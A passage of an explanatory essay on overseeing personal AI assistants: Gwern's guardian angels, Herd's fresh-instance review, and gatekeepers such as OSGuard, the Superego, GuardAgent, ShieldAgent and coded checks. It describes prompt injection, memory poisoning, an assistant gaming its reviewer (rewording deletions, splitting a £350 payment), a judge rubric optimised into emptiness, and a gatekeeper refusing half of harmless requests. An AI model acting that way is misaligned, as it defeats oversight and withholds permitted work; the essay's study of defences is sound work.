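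Gwern describes this resistance to injection as speculation and labels the essay as a whole "possible". He sees guardian angels as one layer in society's defences and says they cannot solve the larger problems of AI alignment, such as overseeing millions of superintelligent systems.

Readers who debated the essay online thought attackers would adapt. Instead of giving orders, an attacker could imitate the user's own thoughts, perhaps with a forged note about something the user decided last week. The comparison with phishing is also only partly reassuring, because people do fall for phishing, which is why Gwern's great-aunt stopped answering her phone. Since the log also includes other people's documents, a good forgery could influence the weights as well as a single decision. Gwern expects regular upgrades and a general advantage for defenders to keep guardian angels ahead.

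Another objection is that copying someone's values may not produce an ally, because many wishes refer to the person who has them. If a user wants to run the family business, a faithful copy might want to run it itself. Gwern also wants the assistant's work to resemble the user's "but with higher quality", and one critic replied that this phrase hides most of the alignment problem. If we knew how to make an imitation of a person much more capable without changing its values, little of that problem would remain. I find this objection hard to answer, and Gwern's promise of frequent questions helps only while the user can still judge the answers.

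### Which of a person's wishes to copy

People want conflicting things. One reader gave the example of a woman addicted to sports betting. Should her guardian angel find her better odds or help her stop? Someone losing their faith or leaving a marriage may want help staying one month and help leaving the next.

When the assistant is uncertain, Gwern generally suggests that it ask the user, but here the answer depends on when it asks. The gambler may say "help me stop" on Monday morning and "place the bet" on Saturday, minutes before the match. Dynamic evaluation could make this worse because it trains the model to predict what the user writes, and if she bets every Saturday, the best prediction is that she will bet again.

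Gwern says that a guardian angel should help its user develop their ideals and character, not just settle for an average of their existing preferences. This favours the Monday answer, but the essay gives no procedure for telling a considered ideal from a passing mood. One reader on Hacker News, a technology forum, didn't want a copy of themselves because they already had enough trouble acting in their own interest.

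Being able to predict a user's choice also doesn't give an assistant permission to make it for them. Another critic imagined an agent that deletes a half-finished project because it predicts, perhaps correctly, that the user will never return to it. The user may still want to keep the files.

### Harmful users and everyone else

A guardian angel that works perfectly for a fraudster would be good at fraud. When a reader raised this in the Hacker News thread on *Guardian Angels*, another reader, not Gwern, replied that the essay's principles do imply amplifying "a scammer's scamming". The essay supports this reading, since one of its core principles is "mental sovereignty", under which no company's constitution or terms of service should steer the assistant against its user. Gwern adds that "the principal's ethics are not the GA-developer's problem".

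Anthropic takes nearly the opposite position with Claude. MINT Lab's *Evaluations of Model Judgment and Safety* (2026) recounts a conversation in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complained that Claude's constitution makes helping the user answerable to a broader good, whereas a lawyer is bound to the client's interest. "I read the Claude constitution as very explicitly not being my guardian angel," Patel said. The comparison with lawyers only partly supports Gwern's position, because a lawyer works for the client but may not help the client commit fraud, and that limit comes from outside the relationship.

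In the essay, third parties would rely mainly on their own guardian angels to screen out the fraudster's messages. But Gwern plans to sell first to chief executives, researchers and others who can afford $1,000 a month, and to reach everyone else as prices fall. Until then, people like the great-aunt would face better-equipped scammers without a guardian angel. Rules that protect strangers would have to come from somewhere other than the user.

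### What exists so far

Gwern founded a startup to develop the idea and in summer 2026 was exploring a prototype trained on his own writing. The plan is to train an existing model with fewer than 100 billion weights on about a gigabyte of text, including more than a million of his chat messages. Software would score the model on how well it predicts recent comments it has not seen. A harder test is whether it can turn a one-sentence topic into an essay Gwern would publish unchanged.

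The essay reports no results. An acquaintance of Gwern's wrote on Hacker News that early samples looked promising, but gave no measurements. *build your exoskeleton* has a similar anecdote, in which the writer talked to a model that friends had fine-tuned on the writer's public essays. It made connections the writer felt almost sure of making too, given time for the research. Neither anecdote shows that such a model could handle a person's bank account, which is much harder than sounding like them in conversation.

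Other companies agree with parts of the diagnosis. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* argues that most AI is trained in a few places and then frozen, so it learns little from the people it serves. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes First Person Labs, a young company that wants to go beyond the saved memories in ChatGPT and Claude Code. Neither piece tests Gwern's safety claims.

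Researchers could test resistance to prompt injection fairly simply. They could train a model on one person's archive, give it access to a dummy inbox, and compare how well it and the original model resist planted instructions. The test would need to include attacks that imitate the user. Gwern, however, regards public benchmarks as a distraction and thinks only the user can judge a guardian angel, by measures such as how often they endorse its decisions and how heavily they edit its drafts. Those measures could show that it is useful, but they would miss harmful actions that the user liked or never noticed.

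### What a gatekeeper would add

If a guardian angel takes 1,000 actions a day and asks the user about 1% of them, the user answers ten questions a day, close to the few hard ones Gwern has in mind. If one in a thousand of the other 990 actions is wrong, the assistant makes about one mistake a day without asking. Its own uncertainty is a poor guide to these mistakes because it was confident enough to act each time.

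A gatekeeper with separate weights and rules could check the payments, deletions and messages among those 990 actions, and it would need to know much less about the user than the guardian angel does. A rule that no project may be deleted without approval would protect the half-finished project regardless of how well the assistant predicts what the user wants. The guardian angel would still be better at interpreting a vague request such as "clear out my inbox", since it knows whether this person tends to archive or delete.

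A gatekeeper could also hold the gambler to a decision she made on Monday. She could set a rule against betting, require a week's wait to lift it, and store it where the assistant's training cannot change it. This would fit Gwern's principle of mental sovereignty, because the user sets the limit herself. A rule against defrauding strangers would be harder to reconcile with that principle, because a fraudster would not choose it and someone else would have to impose it.

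## Internal independent review: fresh model instances that judge each plan

A gatekeeper can be a second copy of the model that runs the assistant. Seth Herd proposed this in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023), soon after AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model to pursue a goal, drew attention to such agents. Before the agent acts on a plan, a new instance of the model reviews it. An instance is one run of a model with its own input, so two instances can have identical weights without having read the same text. Herd compares the agent to a committee and the reviewer to a newcomer who judges the committee's plan without having attended its meeting.

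### From plan to verdict

Suppose the assistant plans to handle the user's request, "pay what I owe and clear out my inbox", by paying the $84 electricity bill and then deleting 4,000 messages that are more than a year old. These numbers are invented.

A new instance receives the plan and the user's goals, but not the conversation that produced the plan. A script prompts it for ways the plan could fail to achieve the goals, and it responds that the user may have meant "archive" by "clear out". The script then prompts it for the worst possible side effect, and it responds that the user could permanently lose a message they need, such as a receipt for a tax return.

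Next, the script prompts five more fresh instances to estimate the probability of that loss, wording the question slightly differently each time. Their estimates are 10%, 25%, 15%, 30% and 20%. Ordinary code calculates the average, 20%, and compares it with a threshold that depends on how bad the harm would be. For a permanent loss of mail the threshold might be 5%, so the script returns the plan to the assistant with a description of the problem. The assistant changes "delete" to "archive", five new estimates average 1.6%, and the plan goes ahead. If the user had explicitly asked for deletion, archiving would not have been an acceptable substitute, and the script would have asked the user what to do.

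Averaging reduces the effect of outlying estimates, even when they are right. Suppose four instances estimate the risk at 1% and the fifth estimates it at 16%, because only the fifth detected that an accountant shares the folder. The average is 4%, and the plan passes. A cautious designer could use the highest estimate instead, but this would cause more false alarms.

The first round of this review takes seven calls to the model. Herd expects developers to accept the extra calls because they already want to know whether a plan will work, and a few questions about harm add little to that check. Herd's later essay *System 2 alignment* suggests reviewing important decisions more thoroughly than minor ones. The reviewer needs written goals or rules to judge plans against, but the 2023 proposal does not specify what they should say.

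### The case for a fresh instance

An agent can go wrong gradually during a long session. It may reason its way to a bad goal or absorb an instruction that a stranger planted in an email. A new instance starts without that history. Herd argues that one instance would have to outsmart several others to get a deliberately harmful plan approved. Anthropic separates its own gatekeeper further by not showing it the assistant's reasoning.

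There is good evidence that models judge their own recent actions too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as code patches and forwarded emails, changing only where each action appeared in the conversation. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a prompt injection if the patch appeared as its own earlier work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably help.

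The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and it shrank or vanished for actions written by other models or people. A developer who tests a self-checking assistant on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well it will check its own work.

For ordinary mistakes, a fresh context seems to matter less. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews on 150 errors planted in 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). It scored them by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct. The model that had produced the work scored 28.6% when reviewing it in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original session, a difference small enough to be chance.

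The plan can also bias the fresh instance that reads it. Herd notes that a plan can contain a prompt injection, such as a phrase calling the plan "very safe and beneficial". A forged invoice could introduce one if the assistant copied the invoice's wording into its payment request.

### Shared blind spots

A reviewer built on the same model as the assistant will tend to overlook the same things, because starting a new session does not change the weights. This matters because most of the dangerous plans that reach the reviewer are ones the assistant has failed to recognise as dangerous.

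Suppose 1,000 of the assistant's draft plans contain a hazard. The assistant detects and fixes 900, and the other 100 go to the reviewer. If the reviewer also detects 90% of hazards, and its mistakes are independent of the assistant's, it misses 10 of the 100. If it shares the assistant's blind spot for half of the 100, at least 50 get through. In both cases, the reviewer could have a false-negative rate of 10% when tested on all 1,000 hazards.

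Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would not catch those 50. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the problem as an effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten if their errors are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. The researchers created ten judges by giving each of five small open models two kinds of prompt, and asked them to choose the better of two answers. The average correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. If the five instances in the inbox example had a correlation of 0.8, another invented figure, their average would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent opinions.

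Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was still right 93.3% of the time, so agreement between strong models is useful evidence, though weaker than agreement between three independent judges.

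Studies disagree on how much it helps to choose a reviewer model from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share substantially more errors when they come from the same developer, and that more accurate models also share more errors. Hossain and colleagues found that, among leading models, sharing a developer made almost no difference on their main test, with correlations of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

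Song found some benefit from using two different models as reviewers. One fresh review by Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the material, and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than from the use of a different model. The experiment was also small, and Song could not check the Claude reviews against the model's raw output.

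A lightweight second model is even less promising. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% as a reviewer, below the model that reviewed its own work in the original session. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, also proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no filter that uses much less compute than the model itself can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

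### What changes when the assistant keeps training

Herd did not think internal review was reliable enough for an agent to run unsupervised. A reviewer can only catch problems the model can understand, and it may approve a plan based on a misreading of the user's goal. Developers will also be tempted to weaken a review that costs too much or rejects too many plans. Herd therefore wanted to combine internal review with safety training and outside review.

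A reader asked in the comments whether the reviewer's verdicts would be used in training. Herd replied that they would be used only to decide whether the agent acted, because developers were not training such agents continuously. Herd thought that future agents would probably learn by writing text files, and that reinforcement learning during use would bring back the dangers of optimising a badly defined goal. The reader expected developers to use reinforcement learning anyway because it would make agents more capable. OpenClaw-RL, which trains an assistant on its user's reactions, is an example of such training.

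Because rejected plans lower the assistant's reward, continuous training encourages it to get plans past the reviewer. It might learn that "tidy old mail" passes more often than "delete 4,000 messages", even if both lead to the same deletions. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports training experiments on a small model, which found that a reviewer can become much less reliable when used as a training signal, and that it matters more for the reviewer's errors to have no exploitable pattern than for its accuracy to be high at the start.

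If the reviewer is a fresh instance of the latest model, it has the assistant's updated weights and therefore any bad lesson the assistant has learned. A developer can avoid this by keeping the reviewer on the version that was tested. Most gatekeepers stay largely fixed after release, according to *LiSA* (2026), a paper on adapting them during use.

Learning through text, as Herd preferred, does not remove the incentive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote an AI judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to human ratings, without changing any weights. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's answers, so it gave every project a default score of 3 out of 5. Those scores happened to be slightly closer to the human ones, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the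 system adopted the empty guide. Wahi's remedy was to let fixed mechanical checks overrule the AI judge.

A learning assistant also needs a check on what it learns. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that developers must check safety when the agent updates itself and again when it acts on the update. *System 2 alignment* extends Herd's review to new beliefs and subgoals as well as actions. A reviewer could then stop the assistant from saving the conclusion that some AI systems are people before it affected any plan. Herd does not claim to know whether this would work for very capable agents.

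### OSGuard: a reviewer that returns its reasons

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested a loop much like Herd's revision step. Their guardrail, or gatekeeper, receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the agent's proposed next action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it returns a short reason and the agent tries again from the same screen. The task ends after two failed retries.

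The researchers built 45 tasks that each combined a harmless request with a trap in the agent's environment. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains other history that should stay. Deleting all the history is the easy way to finish. Each task had a safe solution, and the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete the original versions, which had no traps.

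Before running whole tasks, the researchers tested several guardrails on 324 single actions that people had labelled. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 79.9% correct, ahead of GPT-5.1 with 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 60.2%. Gemini labelled every action from ordinary tasks correctly, but only half of those from tasks with traps.

The agent alone finished 28 of the 45 full tasks safely (62.2%) and caused some damage in the other 17 (37.8%). With Gemini as its guardrail, it again finished 28 safely, caused some damage in 15 (33.3%) and ran out of retries in two. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had finished safely without it.

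With so few tasks, a difference of two could easily be chance, and both models have successors. Still, the guardrail missed most of the traps that fooled the agent, even though it came from a different company. The guardrail's reasons can help the agent revise only if the guardrail detects a problem first.

### When forecasts make an agent safer

The guardrail in OSGuard judged the next action without having to predict its later effects, but answering Herd's question about the worst side effect requires a forecast. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared three setups. In the first, the agent acted without a forecast. In the second, it could ask a model to predict an action's consequences and was free to ignore the answer. In the third, a gate used the forecast to allow the action or send it back for revision, as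 in Herd's design.

They tested four models on digital office work and on chores in a simulated home. The same model acted and made the forecasts in separate roles. The office scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the agent stayed within its limits on tools, files and information, and how much of the task it completed. The household figures are the share of runs that completed the chore and were confirmed safe.

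| Model | Office safety, no forecast | Office safety, optional | Office safety, enforced | Office completion, no forecast | Office completion, enforced | Safe household runs, no forecast | Safe household runs, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
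| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

Enforced forecasts made all four models safer at office work, which is closer to a personal assistant's job than household chores are. But three of the four completed less of their work, and only Gemini had more safe runs on household chores. The enforced check also used about 6.3 times as much text per office task, counting everything the models read and wrote.

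Optional forecasts did little to correct unsafe actions. In the office tests, the agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the change corrected an unsafe action in at most 20% of the recorded cases. Some agents treated a forecast of no risk as permission to go ahead without checking further.

Herd's question depends most on predicting risks several actions ahead, but when Zhao and colleagues tested this, many models missed a larger share of the dangerous steps than they did for the current action. Their overall accuracy could still look good because most steps were safe. A reviewer might correctly judge that archiving a message does no immediate harm but fail to foresee that a later step empties the archive.

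Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts to see how much their content mattered. With Qwen, they replaced each explanation with unrelated text but kept the verdict on whether the action was risky. The safety score rose by 3.5 points compared with the normal enforced check, while completion fell by 10.5. When they also reversed the verdicts, safety reached 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule.

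In this test, Qwen did no better with another model's forecasts than with its own. The enforced check raised Qwen's office safety score by 8.3 points when Qwen made its own forecasts, 2.7 points when Gemini-3.7-Flash made them, and 3.7 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. Qwen's score without forecasts varied by about two points between these comparisons, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

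## The ethics database: written creeds, retrieved rules and rules turned into code

Herd did not specify what rules a reviewer should apply. Military robotics researchers had faced the same question in the 2000s, when Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor". This program sits between a robot's control software and its weapons and can block an attack.

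The governor reads its rules from two stores. One holds the laws of war, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and the other holds the rules for the current mission. Each rule is a logical condition marked as a prohibition or an obligation. If any prohibition applies, the governor stops the attack. Otherwise, it allows the attack only if an obligation requires it. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its attack zone, but the governor blocked the strike because a rule protecting cultural sites covered the cemetery.

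The logic was easier than recognising the soldiers and the cemetery. That task fell to other software, which the designers assumed would eventually be accurate enough. A personal assistant's gatekeeper has a similar weakness, because a rule about strangers' invoices works only if the system can identify which invoices come from strangers.

Amitai and Oren Etzioni (2016), in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, proposed oversight programs for civilian AI. One of their main reasons was that such systems keep learning. A driverless car might learn to speed from other cars, and no person could follow such changes in real time. "AI guardians" would check whether the learning system had strayed. One type, the "ethics bot", would need no written rules because it would infer its owner's moral preferences from records of their behaviour. It might then steer their savings towards green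 companies. But an ethics bot would have the same problem with a gambler as Gwern's guardian angel, since it would infer from her records that she approves of betting.

### The Superego agent

Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, let users choose their rules instead. Their gatekeeper is named after Freud's term for the part of the mind that acts as a conscience. Users pick one or more "creeds", written sets of rules for, say, a vegan household, Jewish dietary law or a company's code of conduct. They set how strictly each creed applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute requirement). A "universal ethical floor" applies whichever creeds they choose. A prototype marketplace is meant to let people publish creeds and adapt each other's.

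Suppose a user with the vegan creed set to 5 asks the assistant to book a birthday dinner, and it proposes a table at a steakhouse. A program intercepts the plan before the assistant makes the booking, and the Superego compares it with the floor and the creed. The Superego can allow the plan, block it, suggest an alternative or ask the user. Here it should block the booking or suggest a restaurant with a vegan menu. At a setting of 2, it might allow the booking with a comment. The setting is a text instruction to a language model, which can misread it even at 5.

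Companies also write rules for their agents, such as the block rules in Anthropic's auto mode and the Custom Rules in OpenAI's dots. The Superego differs by offering a choice of creeds, but Watson and colleagues used only the floor in their harm tests. They planned a trial with a shopper who has a severe nut allergy but reported no results. It is therefore unknown how well the Superego enforces a creed, or whether a 3 differs reliably from a 4.

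The floor did make the models safer. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into harmful answers, it cut the success rate from 9.1% to 2.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second benchmark, AgentHarm, asks agents to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud, and also includes harmless tasks to show how often a gatekeeper overreacts. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were:

| Setup | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
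|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 72.0% | 2.3% |
| With the Superego, early rules | 100% | 52.3% |
| With the Superego, revised rules | 96.6% | 2.27% |

The paper's abstract reports the 100% figure, but few people would keep an assistant that refused half of their harmless requests. The revised version is much more useful. It has a false-negative rate of 3.4% and refuses harmless requests no more often than Claude does alone.

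The researchers reached this result in two main rounds of editing, without retraining any model. They told the Superego to judge whether the assistant should act, and not to refuse because it doubted the assistant's ability. They also told it that automating an account is not spam in itself, and that a user who has access to an account may use it. This is a good argument for written rules, since a developer can read a bad refusal and correct the rule within hours. But the researchers studied the refusals and then retested on the same benchmark, so the final figures probably overstate how well the system works. The assumption about accounts is sensible for most users, but it would also help a thief who has the user's password.

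Six of the 176 harmful requests still got through. One told the assistant to search a clinic's email for people who wanted illegitimate prescriptions and to confirm the ones who had paid. The Superego treated this as fraud prevention, possibly because it had no information that the assistant could send email. A gatekeeper needs a list of the assistant's tools in addition to the rules.

### Writing a program for each check

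Models can be too generous when they interpret a rule. Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this in *GuardAgent* by having a model turn each check into a short program. The operator supplies a description of the agent and the rules in ordinary language. For each action, a model picks out the part of the rules that applies to the user, works out what the agent is trying to access, and plans how to compare the two. It then writes the comparison as code, using functions from an approved list, and a computer runs the code. Examples of earlier checks guide both the planning and the coding.

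One test used 316 questions about intensive-care records, asked by physicians, nurses and administrators with different access rights. One nurse's question required both the medication and diagnosis databases, but nurses were not allowed to open the diagnosis database. A model that judged the case in words wrongly added that database to the nurse's list and granted access. GuardAgent's code compared the databases the question required with those the nurse was allowed to open, and denied access.

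Code made only a small difference on the hospital questions overall. With GPT-4, GuardAgent judged 98.7% of them correctly, against 97.5% for the same model without code. The gap was wider on 200 web tasks with rules such as "no car rental without a driving licence", where the scores were 90.0% with code and 82.5% without. GuardAgent raised no false alarms on those tasks but missed a fifth of the violations. With Llama 3.3 it missed 6%, but it wrongly blocked about 8% of the permitted tasks.

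Xiang and colleagues also tried putting the hospital rules in the agent's own instructions. With GPT-4, the agent caught 90.7% of the violations but correctly answered only 3.2% of the questions it should have answered. The added rules seem to have interfered with its ability to answer legitimate questions, which is another reason to keep them in a separate gatekeeper.

A computer follows the code it runs, but a model still has to write the right code. If the code checks the wrong rule, it will run without errors and let the action through. With GPT-4, GuardAgent did worst on a rule that limited searches for films, music and videos to users in certain countries. The model failed to connect the requests to this rule because the rule was broad and the requests were full of detail.

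### Extracting rules from documents

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts from existing policies, such as a company handbook or the EU's AI Act. GPT-4o extracts the individual policies and translates each into a logical rule about facts that are either true or false. It then goes over the rules repeatedly, splitting vague ones and merging duplicates, and human experts can correct the result. Finally, the system groups the rules by the action they apply to, such as deleting data or buying a product. When the agent acts, ShieldAgent fetches the group for that action, collects the facts and runs code to check each rule.

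GPT-4o will sometimes extract a rule wrongly, and a wrong rule that nobody can override would block harmless actions every day. Chen and colleagues therefore give each rule *r* a weight *θ<sub>r</sub>*, which they learn from examples labelled safe or unsafe. The system compares two possible worlds, one in which the agent acts and one in which it does not:

$$P(\text{world}) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_r \theta_r\,\mathbb{1}[\text{world obeys } r]\Big)$$

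The term in square brackets is 1 if the world obeys the rule and 0 if it does not, and *Z* scales the results into probabilities. ShieldAgent allows the action if the world with the action is more probable than the world without it by at least a chosen margin.

In an invented example, the rule "ask before paying a new account" has weight 3 and the rule "pay bills on time" has weight 1. Paying a new account today satisfies only the second rule, and waiting satisfies only the first. The formula gives paying a probability of 12% and waiting 88%, so with a margin of zero the system blocks the payment. If training had lowered the first weight to 0.5, paying would have a probability of 62% and the system would allow it. Weights reduce false alarms, but they also let one rule override another that the user may have meant as absolute.

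In tests on about 3,000 recorded runs of a web agent, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. GPT-4o found only 31.5% of them when it received the whole policy at once. Asking GPT-4o about each rule in turn raised this to between 69% and 75%, but produced false alarms on 15% to 18% of the safe runs. Checking each rule separately makes false alarms add up, so a model that wrongly reports a violation in 1% of checks will block about 18% of harmless actions if there are 20 rules.

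In some of the unsafe runs, an attacker had filled the agent's memory with false examples. Few other gatekeeper tests involve a corrupted memory. ShieldAgent judged 90.4% of those cases correctly, close to the 91.7% it scored when the attacker had altered web pages instead. An assistant that drifts slowly through honest use might be harder to catch, because each step would look more normal.

ShieldAgent's results were less encouraging in live use, where it checked an agent's actions as the agent worked and sent back explanations. The share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a maps site. These are large gains, but about half of the completed GitLab tasks still broke a rule.

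### What ordinary code can enforce

Both systems depend on language models to write or apply their checks, so neither can guarantee that a rule will be followed. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied symbolic guardrails, which are checks that a programmer writes once and that run the same way every time. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the program confirms that the ticket belongs to the customer. The airline benchmark they used had left its rules in the agent's instructions, so the software did not stop the agent from cancelling a flight that the customer had already taken.

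The researchers examined the rules for three kinds of agent: an airline customer-service agent, a car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. The medical rules came from models and an automated hazard analysis, because no suitable benchmark existed. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), including 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical records. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing a customer's identity with the name on a booking.

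They then ran the agents with and without these checks. In both cases the agents had the full rules in their instructions.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

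When simulated users tried to trick the medical agent, 62% of its runs broke a rule. This rose to 78% when the agent had general web commands instead of eight specific tools, so a narrow set of tools is itself a safeguard. With the checks in place, the violation rate was zero in every test, but this is true by definition because the rate included only violations that the checks can block.

More surprisingly, the agents with guardrails also completed slightly or substantially more of their tasks, despite a common worry that guardrails stop agents from finishing their work. The airline gains could be due to chance, but the gain in the car was statistically significant, as was the medical gain over the agent with the same eight tools. The researchers attribute the gains to the error message a blocked agent receives, which names the rule, so the agent can try a permitted route instead of finishing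 with the wrong result.

These results may not carry over to personal assistants. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety benchmarks for agents and found that 61% had no safety rules for the agent. Another 24% stated only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only five had checkable rules for everything the agent did, and all five covered agents with a narrow job. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. It is much easier to list what an airline agent must never do than to do the same for an assistant that handles someone's whole life. Still, some of a personal assistant's tools, such as its payment tool, have narrow jobs, and a programmer could write rules for each of those separately.

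### Two rules for one inbox

Suppose a user stores two rules, "ask before paying a new payee over £200" and "do not mislead my friends", and then asks the assistant to pay what they owe and clear their inbox.

The inbox contains a £350 invoice from a roofer the user has never paid. Code in the access layer can check the account number against a list of approved accounts and the amount against a £200 limit. The account isn't on the list and the amount is over the limit, so the code asks the user. The invoice's wording can't affect this, because the code never reads it.

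Even this rule needs care. An assistant that has learned that large payments get held up might pay the roofer in two instalments of £175. A better version adds up recent payments:

$$\text{ask if}\quad p \notin K \quad\text{and}\quad a + S_{30}(p) > 200$$

*p* is the account, *a* is the amount in pounds, *K* is the list of accounts the user has approved, and *S*<sub>30</sub> is the total paid to that account in the past 30 days. The first £175 goes through, but the second would bring the total to £350, so the code prompts the user. This works only if paying an account does not automatically add it to *K*, since otherwise the roofer would count as approved after the first instalment. The assistant must also be unable to edit *K*.

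The check also has to cover every way of paying. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a control can check only the actions that pass through it. A rule in the bank tool won't stop the assistant from buying £350 of gift cards in a browser.

Suppose a friend emails to ask whether the user is free on Saturday. The user is planning a surprise party for that friend, so the assistant drafts a reply saying that the user will be away. The reply is misleading, but the user probably wants it. Another draft apologises to a second friend for "only just getting to" a message that the user read a week ago and ignored. Code can confirm that both replies are going to friends, but it can't determine what the friends will believe or whether the user would mind.

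*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the difficulty of turning instructions such as "be empathetic" into criteria that software can check reliably. In the researchers' design, a second model compares each proposed reply with written constraints and can block the reply, have it rewritten or redirect the conversation. It also follows the conversation as a whole, because replies that are acceptable one by one can add up to something harmful, as a series of small excuses to the same friend might. The researchers have used the design for small talk, autism therapy at home and de-escalating difficult behaviour in schools, but they do not claim firm guarantees. They think guardrails can cover a lot with weak enforcement or a little with strong enforcement. The two rules in the inbox are near opposite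 ends of that range.

The same contrast helps with a disagreement about how capable a gatekeeper must be. The Etzionis compare a guardian to a circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. Watson and colleagues warn that an assistant could outmanoeuvre a much less capable gatekeeper. The circuit breaker is a good model for the £200 rule, because the gatekeeper only has to compare two numbers and the assistant can't change the result by arguing. The warning applies to the rule about friends, where the gatekeeper has to understand a message at least as well as the assistant that wrote it.

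A user who wants more certainty can replace a vague rule with a cruder one that code can enforce. Hong and colleagues give the example of an airline rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". The user of a personal assistant could likewise require approval for every message to a friend. The user would then see any misleading message before it was sent, but would also have to read routine ones such as "see you at eight".

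### Missing and conflicting rules

No database can cover everything an assistant might meet, especially if the assistant keeps learning new ways to do its job. The governor dealt with gaps by forbidding an attack unless a rule required it. An assistant that needed a rule for every email would be useless, but a designer could require one for actions that are hard to undo. If no rule covered deleting a shared folder, the gatekeeper would ask the user. The user could then turn the answer into a new rule, so the database would grow from real cases.

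In a separate article, Etzioni and Etzioni raised a more basic doubt about storing ethics in machines. They argued that there is little need to teach machines ethics, because people can deal with much of the problem through the kind of ethical choices they have always made. The £200 rule fits this view because the user has made the choice and the machine only compares numbers. The rule about friends does not fit, since the user has stated a value but left the choices to the machine.

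Rules can also conflict. A user might have one creed that favours local shops and another that favours saving money. Ranking creeds by strictness is simple, but then a trivial breach of a strict creed counts for more than a serious breach of a looser one. Watson and colleagues are working on a scheme that gives each creed a weight *w* and each breach a severity *s*, and chooses the plan with the lowest total cost:

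$$C = \sum_i w_i\, s_i$$

Suppose the local-shops creed has weight 4 and the saving creed weight 2. Buying a kettle from a chain breaches the first with a severity of 0.5, for a penalty of 2.0 (4 × 0.5). Buying it locally for £15 more breaches the second with a severity of 0.8, for a penalty of 1.6 (2 × 0.8), so the assistant buys locally. If the model had put the first severity at 0.3, the penalty for using the chain would have been 1.2, and the assistant would have bought the kettle there. The severities are guesses, which is a good reason to send close or serious conflicts to the user, as the researchers also suggest. The scheme is still theoretical.

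### Rules that never reach the gatekeeper

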